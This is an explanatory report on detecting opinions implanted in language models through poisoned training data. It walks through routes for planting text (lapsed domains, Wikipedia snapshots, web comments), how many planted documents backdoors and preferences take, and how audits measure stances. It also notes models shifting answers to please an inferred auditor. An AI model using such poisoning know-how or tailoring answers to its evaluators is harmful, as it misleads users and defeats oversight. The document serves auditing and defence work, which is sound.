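# Detecting implanted opinions in language models trained on partly untrusted data

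## What an implanted opinion is and what an auditor has to show

A large language model learns to produce text by training on a vast collection of other people's writing. Much of that writing comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. When a model leans towards one side of a contested question, the lean may reflect what thousands of unconnected authors have written, or it may come from a few hundred documents that someone put online in the hope that a model would learn from them. The second kind of lean is an *implanted opinion*, a stance that exists because someone placed text in the training data to produce it. "Opinion" here means a pattern in the model's answers, whether or not the model believes anything.

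A *stance* is the side a model tends to take on a contested question, measured over many prompts. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, use the word similarly and prefer it to "bias" because people tend to think a "bias" needs correcting. The *stance score* is the share of test items on which the model favours one named side, from 0 to 100%.

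### Where the text comes from

Developers train a model in stages. The first and largest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The result is a *base model*, which continues a passage fluently but follows instructions poorly. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good results. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this sequence for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also released the data for every stage.

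Ettinger and colleagues' pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports about 45 billion tokens of post-training data for the model family, less than a hundredth as much. The two stages overlap slightly, since Ettinger and colleagues mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the late training of the base model.

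About 76% of the pretraining tokens come from Common Crawl, a foundation that archives public web pages. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion crawled documents. Automatic filters removed spam, adult content, repetitive text, pages of unsuitable length and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 9.7 billion. A quality score then helped decide which pages went into the final mix and how many times each was repeated, with the best-rated appearing up to seven times.

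These steps do not establish who wrote a page or why. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that current filters work mainly on whole documents and do not separate a page's main text from text that visitors add below it. People cannot check the documents instead, because a reader spending one second on each, day and night, would need more than 120 years to get through the Olmo 3 mix.

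Researchers therefore take samples. Ceron and colleagues drew 500,000 documents from that corpus, which is plenty for estimating its general political lean. But if the corpus had contained 300 planted documents, the sample would have had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of including any of them.

### Three findings, and a bottle dispute

*Poisoning* is the security term for adding or altering training data to change what a model does. A well-known result is the *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. An implanted opinion usually needs no trigger, so ordinary questions can bring it out.

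Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank systematic ideological bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about political topics. That seems right about detecting a bias, but Banerjee and Aarne also say that tracing one to particular training examples is difficult when a model has trained on trillions of tokens.

In an invented example, a country wants to recover more of its empty drink bottles. Some people want a deposit scheme, in which buyers pay a small sum per bottle and get the money back when they return the bottle to a shop. Others want kerbside collection, in which councils pick bottles up from homes. An auditor gives an assistant called Larch 200 test items on the dispute. Its answers favour the deposit scheme on 156 of them, a stance score of 78%, while comparable models score between 50% and 58%. Larch's training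 data contains 300 documents, mostly blog posts and comments, that praise deposits in rather similar language. These documents are the *slice*, the set of training documents suspected of causing a stance.

To say that someone implanted Larch's preference is to assert three findings at once:

- *Departure*: the stance departs from a reasonable comparison.
- *Dependence*: the stance depends on a small slice of the training data.
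- *Planting*: someone put the slice there to produce the stance.

A model can show departure without dependence. Suppose Larch's developer happened to collect far more text from countries where deposit schemes have run for decades. The training data would then include tens of thousands of independent writers who favour deposits, and Larch would score about 78% whichever 300 documents the auditor removed.

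A model's opinion can depend on a few documents even if nobody planted them. Suppose Larch is asked a narrower question, such as whether the deposit should also cover wine pouches, and the corpus contains only five relevant documents: two trade-journal articles, a council report, a student's thesis and a letter to a newspaper. All five writers are honest and happen to say yes. Without those documents, Larch would lose its lean towards yes. This often happens with rare topics, so a stance that depends on a handful of documents is weak evidence of tampering until the auditor knows how many documents on the topic there are.

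An implanted opinion can also produce an ordinary score. A planted slice of training data might raise Larch's score from 35% to 54%, which is typical of its peers, and an auditor who follows up only unusual scores would not investigate it. A campaign might also post 300 comments that change nothing because Larch would have favoured deposits anyway. This is attempted poisoning, but Larch has no implanted opinion.

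People can disagree about which comparison is reasonable, and an even 50% is often wrong. Banerjee and Aarne note that different groups have incompatible views of what counts as neutral. Using 50% can mislead even on topics that are barely political. Graf and colleagues tested small base models on pairs of rival companies, and models trained without planted text still favoured one named side 52% to 55% of the time.

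Other models are a better baseline, but they learn from much of the same web text. Ceron and colleagues picked model families whose training corpora do not overlap, yet the political stances in the pretraining corpora still had an average correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). Someone who planted text widely enough could shift every model in the comparison together.

### Dependence as a counterfactual

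The comparison an auditor would really like is with Larch as it would have been without the 300 documents. Such a *clean baseline* is a model trained in the same way without the suspected slice, and it gives dependence an exact meaning:

*dependence on the slice = stance score of the model trained on all the data − stance score of the model trained without the slice*

If the clean Larch scores 56%, the dependence is 78 − 56 = 22 percentage points.

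Graf and colleagues did this subtraction in an experiment, adding planted text to a clean corpus instead of removing it from a dirty one. When one in a thousand training tokens came from planted text, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) preferred the promoted company 71.5% of the time. The clean model of the same size preferred it 52.5% of the time, so the dependence was 19 points. After post-training on data with no planted text, the gap shrank to 2.6 points. A dependence figure applies only to the model and training stage at which it was measured, so an auditor who has one for the base model still needs one for the assistant that people use.

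Two training runs on identical data can end with slightly different scores, so a gap of a point or two may be noise unless several runs show it. If the auditor removes every document that mentions bottle deposits, Larch's preference will probably change, but that proves very little. The slice has to be small compared with all the text on the question, and removing it should change the preference more than removing 300 other documents about deposits picked at random.

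Redundancy is the worse problem. For example, a campaign might plant two batches of 300 documents, either of which is enough to implant the opinion. Removing one batch would leave the score at 78%, so an auditor who tests the batches one at a time would wrongly clear both.

### What else could explain the score

The most ordinary explanation for a model's stance is *broad evidence*, meaning support spread over many independent sources in the training data. Ceron and colleagues give some reason to treat this as the default. They measured stances on eight policy issues in samples of training documents and in the answers of models trained on those corpora, and found an average correlation of 0.88 between the two. Most of the base models already showed the match. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and they say that they found an association, not a cause. Still, when a model's lean matches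 that of its corpus as a whole, the lean can be explained without assuming that someone planted it.

Text can also be one-sided even if nobody meant it to influence a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, gives the example of Russian-language pages about LGBT rights. Russian law suppresses other views, so text crawled from the web disproportionately carries the state's view. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, liken the influence of state media to poisoning, but add that "it does not necessarily require intent".

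A stance that a model learns from slanted text counts as implanted here only if someone meant the text to reach a model. The distinction may not matter to a user who gets the slanted answer. It matters to an auditor because calling a stance implanted accuses someone of planting it, rather than just reporting a flaw in the available text.

A developer's own choices in post-training can also shape a model's opinions. In the Olmo 3 corpora, Ceron and colleagues counted about 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in pretraining and about 6.3 in the first stage of post-training, without suggesting that anyone planned it. Other developers slant their models' output deliberately. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* deals with content restrictions that companies apply because the state requires them. Attackers can poison post-training data too,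 although Banerjee and Aarne think they would usually need inside access.

Some causes lie outside training. An operator could instruct Larch to speak well of deposits in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's question. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic. An assistant with web search may also just repeat the pages it retrieves, including planted ones. In that case, the lean should disappear once search is off, and retraining would not help.

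These causes are hard to separate from the outside. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* observes that a developer's home region simultaneously affects the choice of training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules.

### What each level of access can reach

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the developer provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (asking questions and observing answers), white-box access (the model's weights and internal workings) and outside-the-box access (documentation, code, training data). For implanted opinions, training data should be treated as a separate level because white-box access typically excludes it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. The table shows what is possible in principle.

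| Access | Departure | Dependence | Planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Yes, against other models | No, hints at best | No |
| Model weights | Yes, with system prompt and search out of the way | No, hints at best | No |
| Weights and training data | Yes | An estimate | In part, from the documents' origin, dates and wording |
| The means to retrain | Yes, against a clean baseline | Yes, by measurement | In part, from the same evidence |

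An auditor can show that Larch is unusual just by asking it questions, but only if the auditor thinks to ask about bottles. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method with a similar limitation. The method compares the outputs of a fine-tuned model (one trained further on a narrower set of examples) with those of its base version to find which task an attacker poisoned. It worked on more than 200 models with few false alarms, but it failed on most of the poisoned models when the list of candidate tasks left out the poisoned one. Harmless fine-tuning also produces changes that are hard to tell from poisoning.

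An auditor who has the weights can run Larch without a system prompt or search, and can also fit a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to read off one property, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. A probe may show how Larch represents claims about deposits, but the auditor cannot use it to identify the documents responsible.

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for documents that may have implanted an opinion. *BM25*, a standard keyword-search score, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. *Training data attribution* estimates how much each training document contributed to a model's behaviour. One method, the *influence function*, is a formula that estimates how a model's output would change if a document counted for slightly more or less in training. To target the model's stance on bottles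 rather than bottles in general, an auditor can use a *contrast query*, a pair of texts that differ only in which side they favour.

Some evidence suggests that this level of access matters. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. This was a single game, and the teams were looking for an objective rather than an opinion. In the paper's own experiments on fairness audits, the number of queries and the computing power used mattered more than access to the model's internals.

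Few outsiders get this far in practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were least open about their training data and the computing power used for training. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

An auditor who has the data, the training code and enough hardware can run a *removal test*, retraining the model without the slice to see whether the stance disappears. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that one full run of their 32-billion-parameter model takes about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates, and a careful test needs more than one run. Waight and colleagues wanted to vary a large model's training data this way but judged it "prohibitively expensive", so they gave an existing smaller model extra training instead.

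Even unlimited retraining can't show whether someone planted the documents deliberately. Larch's 22 points would look the same whether the 300 documents came from a contractor hired to influence chatbots or from a club of recycling enthusiasts who had never thought about language models. Evidence of planting comes from who registered the sites, when the posts appeared, whether the accounts are connected and who paid, and much of it is not on the developer's computers.

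## How much planted text it takes to shift an opinion

Before searching Larch's training data, an auditor needs some idea of how much planted text to look for. Finding 300 documents takes a different kind of search from finding 3 million, and 300 are much easier for an attacker to plant. The number an attacker must publish depends on what share of them reaches the corpus and how much text in the corpus it takes to change a model's behavior. Researchers have mostly measured these separately, and they know far more about how much text it takes to implant a backdoor than to shift an opinion.

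### Getting into the corpus

Most early work on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked whether an outsider could. They studied ten image datasets whose maintainers distributed lists of web links instead of the images themselves. Some of the linked domains had lapsed, so anyone who bought them could have changed what later users downloaded. Carlini and colleagues calculated that someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, one of the larger sets, for $60. They looked for signs that anyone had done so and found none.

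They also studied Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. A snapshot can preserve a bad edit that editors reverse soon afterwards. They made no edits, but estimated from the edit history that an attacker could get altered text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, with a median of 8.2% for other languages. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. After they warned the maintainers of the ten image datasets, six adopted integrity checks, which let a user confirm that a downloaded file is the one originally listed.

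The Wikipedia estimate matters less now than it did. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) combined it with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an older corpus and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up a far smaller share of the Olmo 3 corpus, so the same calculation gives less than 0.003%. To plant much more than that, an attacker has to use other websites.

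Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one such route, the comment sections under web pages. They multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

*P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)*

*= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%*

The first factor comes from 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl release, of which 3.4% had comments. For the other two, Graf and colleagues took saved copies of pages, replaced the existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the processing tools behind the Olmo 3 corpus. The software that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters then discarded most of the pages. Only 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and the like, 40.4% of those passed the language check, and 47.1% of the remainder scored well enough on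 quality, which leaves 5.5%. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%, so the planted text was not the main reason pages failed. (The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%, but the factors multiply to 0.13%.)

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Nearly all of these attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily handle this.

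The 0.13% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and it would be a share of the corpus only if the attacker tried every page in the crawl. Their comparison with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of documents in the Olmo 3 data, is therefore misleading, as is their conclusion that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia.

The estimate's first factor also includes pages that display comments but do not let strangers post them. In a separate count, 23% of the pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account. If only those pages are open to an attacker, the overall probability falls to about 0.03%, and planting 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. The estimate also does not account for moderators and spam filters, because nobody posted anything on a live site. All the survival figures come from one developer's pipeline, and a company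 that strips comments before training would remove all of this text. The 0.13% is best read as a rough order of magnitude for one open corpus. It does not apply to attackers who publish on their own sites, as in the Pravda case covered later.

Adverts do not work as a way to plant text in Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in its pages and found no text adverts, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

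Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In one of their smaller experiments, Graf and colleagues did this to several hundred pages with planted text. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and a backdoor's trigger in 6.7%, but claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. An opinion needs only its meaning to survive, not the exact characters that a backdoor depends on. But the rephrased copy in the training data may share few words with the original post, so an auditor who searches for the original wording could miss it.

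### What 250 documents can do

The figure of 250 planted documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training data. Each planted document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

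Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the *perplexity* of a model's output, which is higher the less predictable the text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest models needed no more planted documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

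This is strong evidence about simple backdoors but weak evidence about whether 250 blog posts could change Larch's view of bottle deposits. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the model learns what should follow it from the planted documents alone. But the corpus contains plenty of other documents about bottle deposits, and a planted opinion has to outweigh the many that argue the other way.

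Souly and colleagues tested one other backdoor during pretraining, which also relied on a trigger and switched the model from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more planted data, and whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

### Planted preferences in base models

Zhang and colleagues tested something close to an opinion. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text. The planted text covered 50 comparisons between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted answer was always false, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. It contained no trigger and consisted of short chats in which an assistant favoured the chosen side. They then gave each model new questions on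 the same comparisons and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the planted answer than to the opposite one.

Even after post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is smaller than California. The factual results are more impressive, since an ordinary web corpus presumably contains plenty of text that names Everest as the highest mountain.

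However, this was a lot of planted text. A tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or a million for each of the 100 comparisons if they shared it equally. With 40 training questions per comparison, the same short exchanges must have been repeated hundreds of times. Zhang and colleagues also report that poisoning works at 0.001%, but they tested that rate only on a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish.

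Graf and colleagues tested lower doses on preferences. They reused three of the product comparisons (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter. Their largest model has 1.3 billion parameters, so it was trained on about 52 billion tokens. The lowest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 planted passages averaging 37.5 words (about 50 tokens) each. These passages raised the base model's preference for the promoted company by 11.2 percentage points, to 63.7%.

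The table shows some of their other results, converted in the same way. Shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size. The planted passages look like chats between a user and an assistant.

| Planted passages (approx.) | Share of tokens | Model parameters | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.001% | 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 |
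| 5,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 6,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 60,000 | 0.01% | 709 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1.3 billion | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 600,000 | 0.1% | 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, roughly the first 50,000 passages produced nearly all of the shift in opinion. In the largest model, increasing the number of passages from 100,000 to a million added 0.3 points.

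An auditor comparing a slice with these experiments should count tokens as well as documents, because the planted documents differ greatly in length. The 250 that Souly and colleagues planted were about 1,680 tokens each and came to 420,000 tokens in total, not far short of the 520,000 tokens in 10,000 of the short passages.

Graf and colleagues planted 40 distinct question-and-answer pairs per comparison, so each one appeared about 260 times in the 10,000 passages. If a real campaign repeated text this way, an auditor could look for the same short passage in otherwise unrelated pages.

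Experiments with synthetic documents in *Believe It or Not* (2025) suggest that varying the text helps implant false facts, at least implausible ones.

Implanting a false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and implausible facts took more. Training repeatedly on 2,000 documents, instead of once on 40,000 different ones, worked well for plausible facts. For one far-fetched claim, however, measured belief was 50% with the repeated documents, compared with 80% with the 40,000 different ones.

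*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a flattening similar to the one in the table. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 false facts had a belief rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. In both papers, the documents were concentrated in further training of an existing model, so these document counts may not carry over to documents scattered through pretraining.

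Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted medical misinformation into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their study on AHRQ PSNet. NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to significantly raise the risk of medical harm. The corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, so a good score on general tests does not make an audit unnecessary. But a harmful medical answer is not a stance on a contested question, and an auditor cannot work out from the percentage alone how many documents to look for.

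### What is left after post-training

The shifts were much smaller after post-training (last column of the table). At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift, the 709-million-parameter model 4%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 14%.

Part of this fall may come from the way Graf and colleagues asked the questions. They tested each base model in the same format as its planted text, but questioned the post-trained models in a standard chat format. Some of the preference may have remained after post-training but not carried over to the chat format.

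It is also doubtful that the 2.6 points left in the largest model are real. Each score rests on three comparisons with 20 test items apiece, or 60 items. If every item were a simple win or loss, the standard error of a score near 50% would be:

*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points*

The actual error is probably smaller. The clean and poisoned models answered the same items, which removes some of the noise, and the published scores are not multiples of 1/60, so they seem to be averages of grades finer than win or loss. But Graf and colleagues give no error bars and report no repeat runs, so we can't tell how much smaller the error is.

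The pattern of results doesn't support a real effect. In the largest model, doses of planted text that differed a hundredfold produced shifts of +2.3, +3.3 and +2.6 points, with no sign that more text produced a larger shift. When the planted passages had no question-and-answer labels, which makes them look most like ordinary prose, the shift was −0.3 points.

All three positive shifts also depend on a single clean model, which scored 51.3% after post-training. The clean models of the other four sizes scored between 53.5% and 56.5%. If this one had scored 53.5%, the three shifts would have been +0.1, +1.1 and +0.5.

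For the chat-style passages, all 15 shifts measured after post-training are positive, across five model sizes and three doses. The 15 comparisons share five clean models, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent results, but it would still be a bit surprising if the passages had no effect. The shifts of 5 to 7 points in the smallest models are probably real. At 1.3 billion parameters, the data cannot distinguish a small effect from none. To detect a gap of 2.6 points between two models at two standard errors, an auditor would need about 3,000 independent win-or-loss items for each model.

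Post-training may not remove a planted opinion. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, planted beliefs survived both *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on example answers, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Ceron and colleagues found that models' broad leanings match those of their training data and that this match also persists across post-training stages, though these leanings were not planted.

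*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on a model's general conduct. A model pretrained with added text about well-behaved AI systems had a misalignment rate of 9% after post-training, against 34% for a model that had the same post-training without the added text. Adding text about badly behaved AI also produced a rate below 34%. The effect of pretraining text can therefore persist through post-training without moving the model toward the behavior the text describes.

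*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on this kind of training as mixed. Some earlier studies it reviews found that the effects persisted through reinforcement learning, while another found that they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

Post-training can add bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracks bias in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model across its released training stages. The share of test cases showing bias rose from about 18% after pretraining to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Bias that the paper classes as deep, much of it from pretraining, stayed about the same throughout.

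The post-training method seems to matter a lot. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to give copies of a model different degrees of preference for Democratic or Republican answers to survey questions, then trained the copies further on different mixtures of the two. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed the preference, whatever its starting strength. DPO on a balanced mixture left the preference close to its starting strength, and undoing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers, some models did not return to an even balance under any mixture.

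These preferences came from post-training, so ones that arise in pretraining may behave differently. Liu and colleagues also found that a model could pass its preferences to another model that learned from its outputs, even when those outputs contained no explicit opinion questions. The planted documents might then be in the first model's training data but not the second's.

If an auditor has access to both the base model and the assistant, it makes sense to test both, because a planted preference may be several times larger in the base model and therefore much easier to detect.

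### Number or share

Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of planted documents determines whether an attack works, and that the share of the corpus those documents make up hardly matters. Their evidence is good for simple backdoors. They varied the amount of clean text for models of a fixed size, and in a separate fine-tuning experiment they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 with little effect on the attack.

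The preference results look similar at first. In the table, about 5,000 passages moved the smallest base model by 9.5 points. About 6,000 passages moved a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points, even though they made up a ten times smaller share of the tokens. The same happens at 50,000 and 60,000 passages. The base-model shifts rise fairly steadily with the number of passages, then level off.

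But the models also differ in size, and larger models may learn more from rare text, which could cancel out the effect of a smaller share. Within any one model size, Graf and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so the number of passages and their share rose together. Separating the two effects would require training models of one size on the same planted opinion and varying only the amount of other text, which none of these studies does.

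There is some evidence that planted text's share of the training data matters. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall the details. When the biographies made up 20% of the tokens, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the details, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Recall began to rise once the biographies' share passed about 30%.

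Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model can store only so much, so it predicts best overall when it leaves out rarely needed facts. With 320,000 biographies, each one made up only about 0.00006% of the tokens at the 20% setting. The threshold falls as models get larger, which fits the idea that greater size can make up for a smaller share. These thresholds do not transfer to opinions, because recalling someone's birthplace exactly is harder than leaning slightly towards Boeing.

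Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also study share, but they measure damage to a model's general quality. They model the relative rise in perplexity on clean text as

*Δ(ε) ≈ C × εᵃ*

where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Under standard smoothness assumptions *a* would be 2, so a tenth as much poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs *a* was not a whole number, and the fit changed with model size and training time. This is no guide to how a stance responds, because a model can change its mind about bottles without getting any worse at predicting text in general.

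How far planted text shifts a model's opinion may depend on its share of the text on that question. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest this. When their post-training data was evenly split, the models mostly ended up near an even balance, despite having seen many examples in favour of each side. The number of examples for one side can't explain this result alone, because the opposing examples mattered just as much. If pretraining works similarly, 300 planted documents could dominate a question that hardly anyone has written about and make no difference to one with 100,000 documents on each side.

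It is uncertain whether the shift depends on the number of planted passages or on their share of the corpus, and the answer greatly changes how many passages it would take. The Olmo 3 mix has about 114 times as many tokens as the training data for Graf and colleagues' largest model. If the number matters, 10,000 short passages might still shift a base model by about 11 points, but if the share matters, the same shift would take about 1.2 million passages.

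The two cases also differ in how feasible the attack is. If 0.13% of attempts to plant a passage through comments succeed, an attacker would need nearly 8 million attempts to get 10,000 passages into the corpus and about 900 million attempts to get 1.2 million in. The larger number of attempts equals more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl.

At 500 tokens each, Larch's 300 documents would come to 150,000 tokens, less than a third of the lowest dose given to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The 22-point dependence in the example is larger than any shift that Graf and colleagues measured, even in a base model. A dependence that large is conceivable on a question with little other text about it. On a widely discussed question, an auditor who finds only 300 suspicious documents should look for more of them, or for another cause, before attributing all 22 points to the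 slice.

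## Measuring the stance and ruling out other causes

Larch's 78% score comes from its answers to 200 particular items. Other items on the same dispute could change the score, and with some methods they could change it a lot. Before searching for documents, an auditor should check that the lean appears under several methods and that nothing simpler than the training data explains it.

### Survey questions

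Researchers began by giving models questionnaires written for people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) describes two examples from 2023. Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test, an online quiz, and placed it on the libertarian left. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with people's answers to Pew Research surveys, and found that leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the public as a whole.

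The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A quiz like this is easy to score and compare with human answers, but it measures which option a model picks when forced to choose, and many models won't choose unless the researcher insists.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that ten of twelve earlier papers using the Political Compass quiz on language models had insisted on a valid answer. Without that insistence, four of the ten models tested never gave one, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

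They then gave the quiz to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B in ten nearly identical wordings. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. When asked for blog posts and opinion pieces instead, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, so the multiple-choice format probably encouraged agreement.

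Newer models have the same problem. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the quiz to eight newer open models in 14 languages, varying the wording, answer format and other details across 300 configurations. Most models still landed on the libertarian left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected their exact position. Some question sets give more stable results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and reports that the models' centre-left pattern stays the same when the prompts are paraphrased.

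Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six leading models the 500 Pew questions that divide Democrats and Republicans most. When the prompt said nothing about the asker, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt first said the asker was a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% for a progressive Democrat. In a follow-up, the models had to guess which answer the asker wanted, and they ​chose the Democrat-leaning one 75% of the time when the asker's identity wasn't stated.

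Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an ordinary audit partly measures how a model adjusts its answers to suit the kind of person it infers is auditing it. The size of the Republican shift supports this. The lopsidedness of the shifts is weaker evidence, because a model that starts at 75% can rise only 25 points but can fall 75, and such a ceiling would produce the correlations they report across models.

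For Larch, the auditor can ask each bottle question in three ways: without stating an identity, as a shopkeeper who dislikes handling returned bottles, and as a council recycling officer. A preference for deposits that appears in all three is better evidence of a stance than a higher score in only one.

### Ordinary requests and the models that grade them

Few people give chatbots questionnaires, so newer tests use requests people actually make. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and replaced the subject of each with a blank. They filled the blanks with 212 political issues, phrased neutrally, positively or negatively, producing 2.49 million prompts. They ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models and sampled five responses to each prompt, so each model wrote 5,000 texts on every neutrally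 phrased issue.

Another language model rated the texts on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against, and put refusals in a separate class. Röttger and colleagues checked this grader against 500 texts that people had labelled. Most of its mistakes were confusing texts wholly on one side with texts mostly on that side, and it almost never confused support with opposition.

Each of the eight models took the same position in at least half its texts on more than 70% of the issues. This figure overstates how opinionated the models are, because it counts "neutral" as a position. GPT-4o-mini had a majority position on 180 issues, but that position was neutral on 69 of them. Some of the others were issues like domestic violence, where hardly anyone would want balance.

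Neutral answers also complicate the stance score. If Larch favours deposits in 30% of its texts, kerbside collection in 5% and neither in the rest, its stance score for deposits is 30%, even though it clearly leans towards deposits. An auditor who grades free text should report the shares for both sides.

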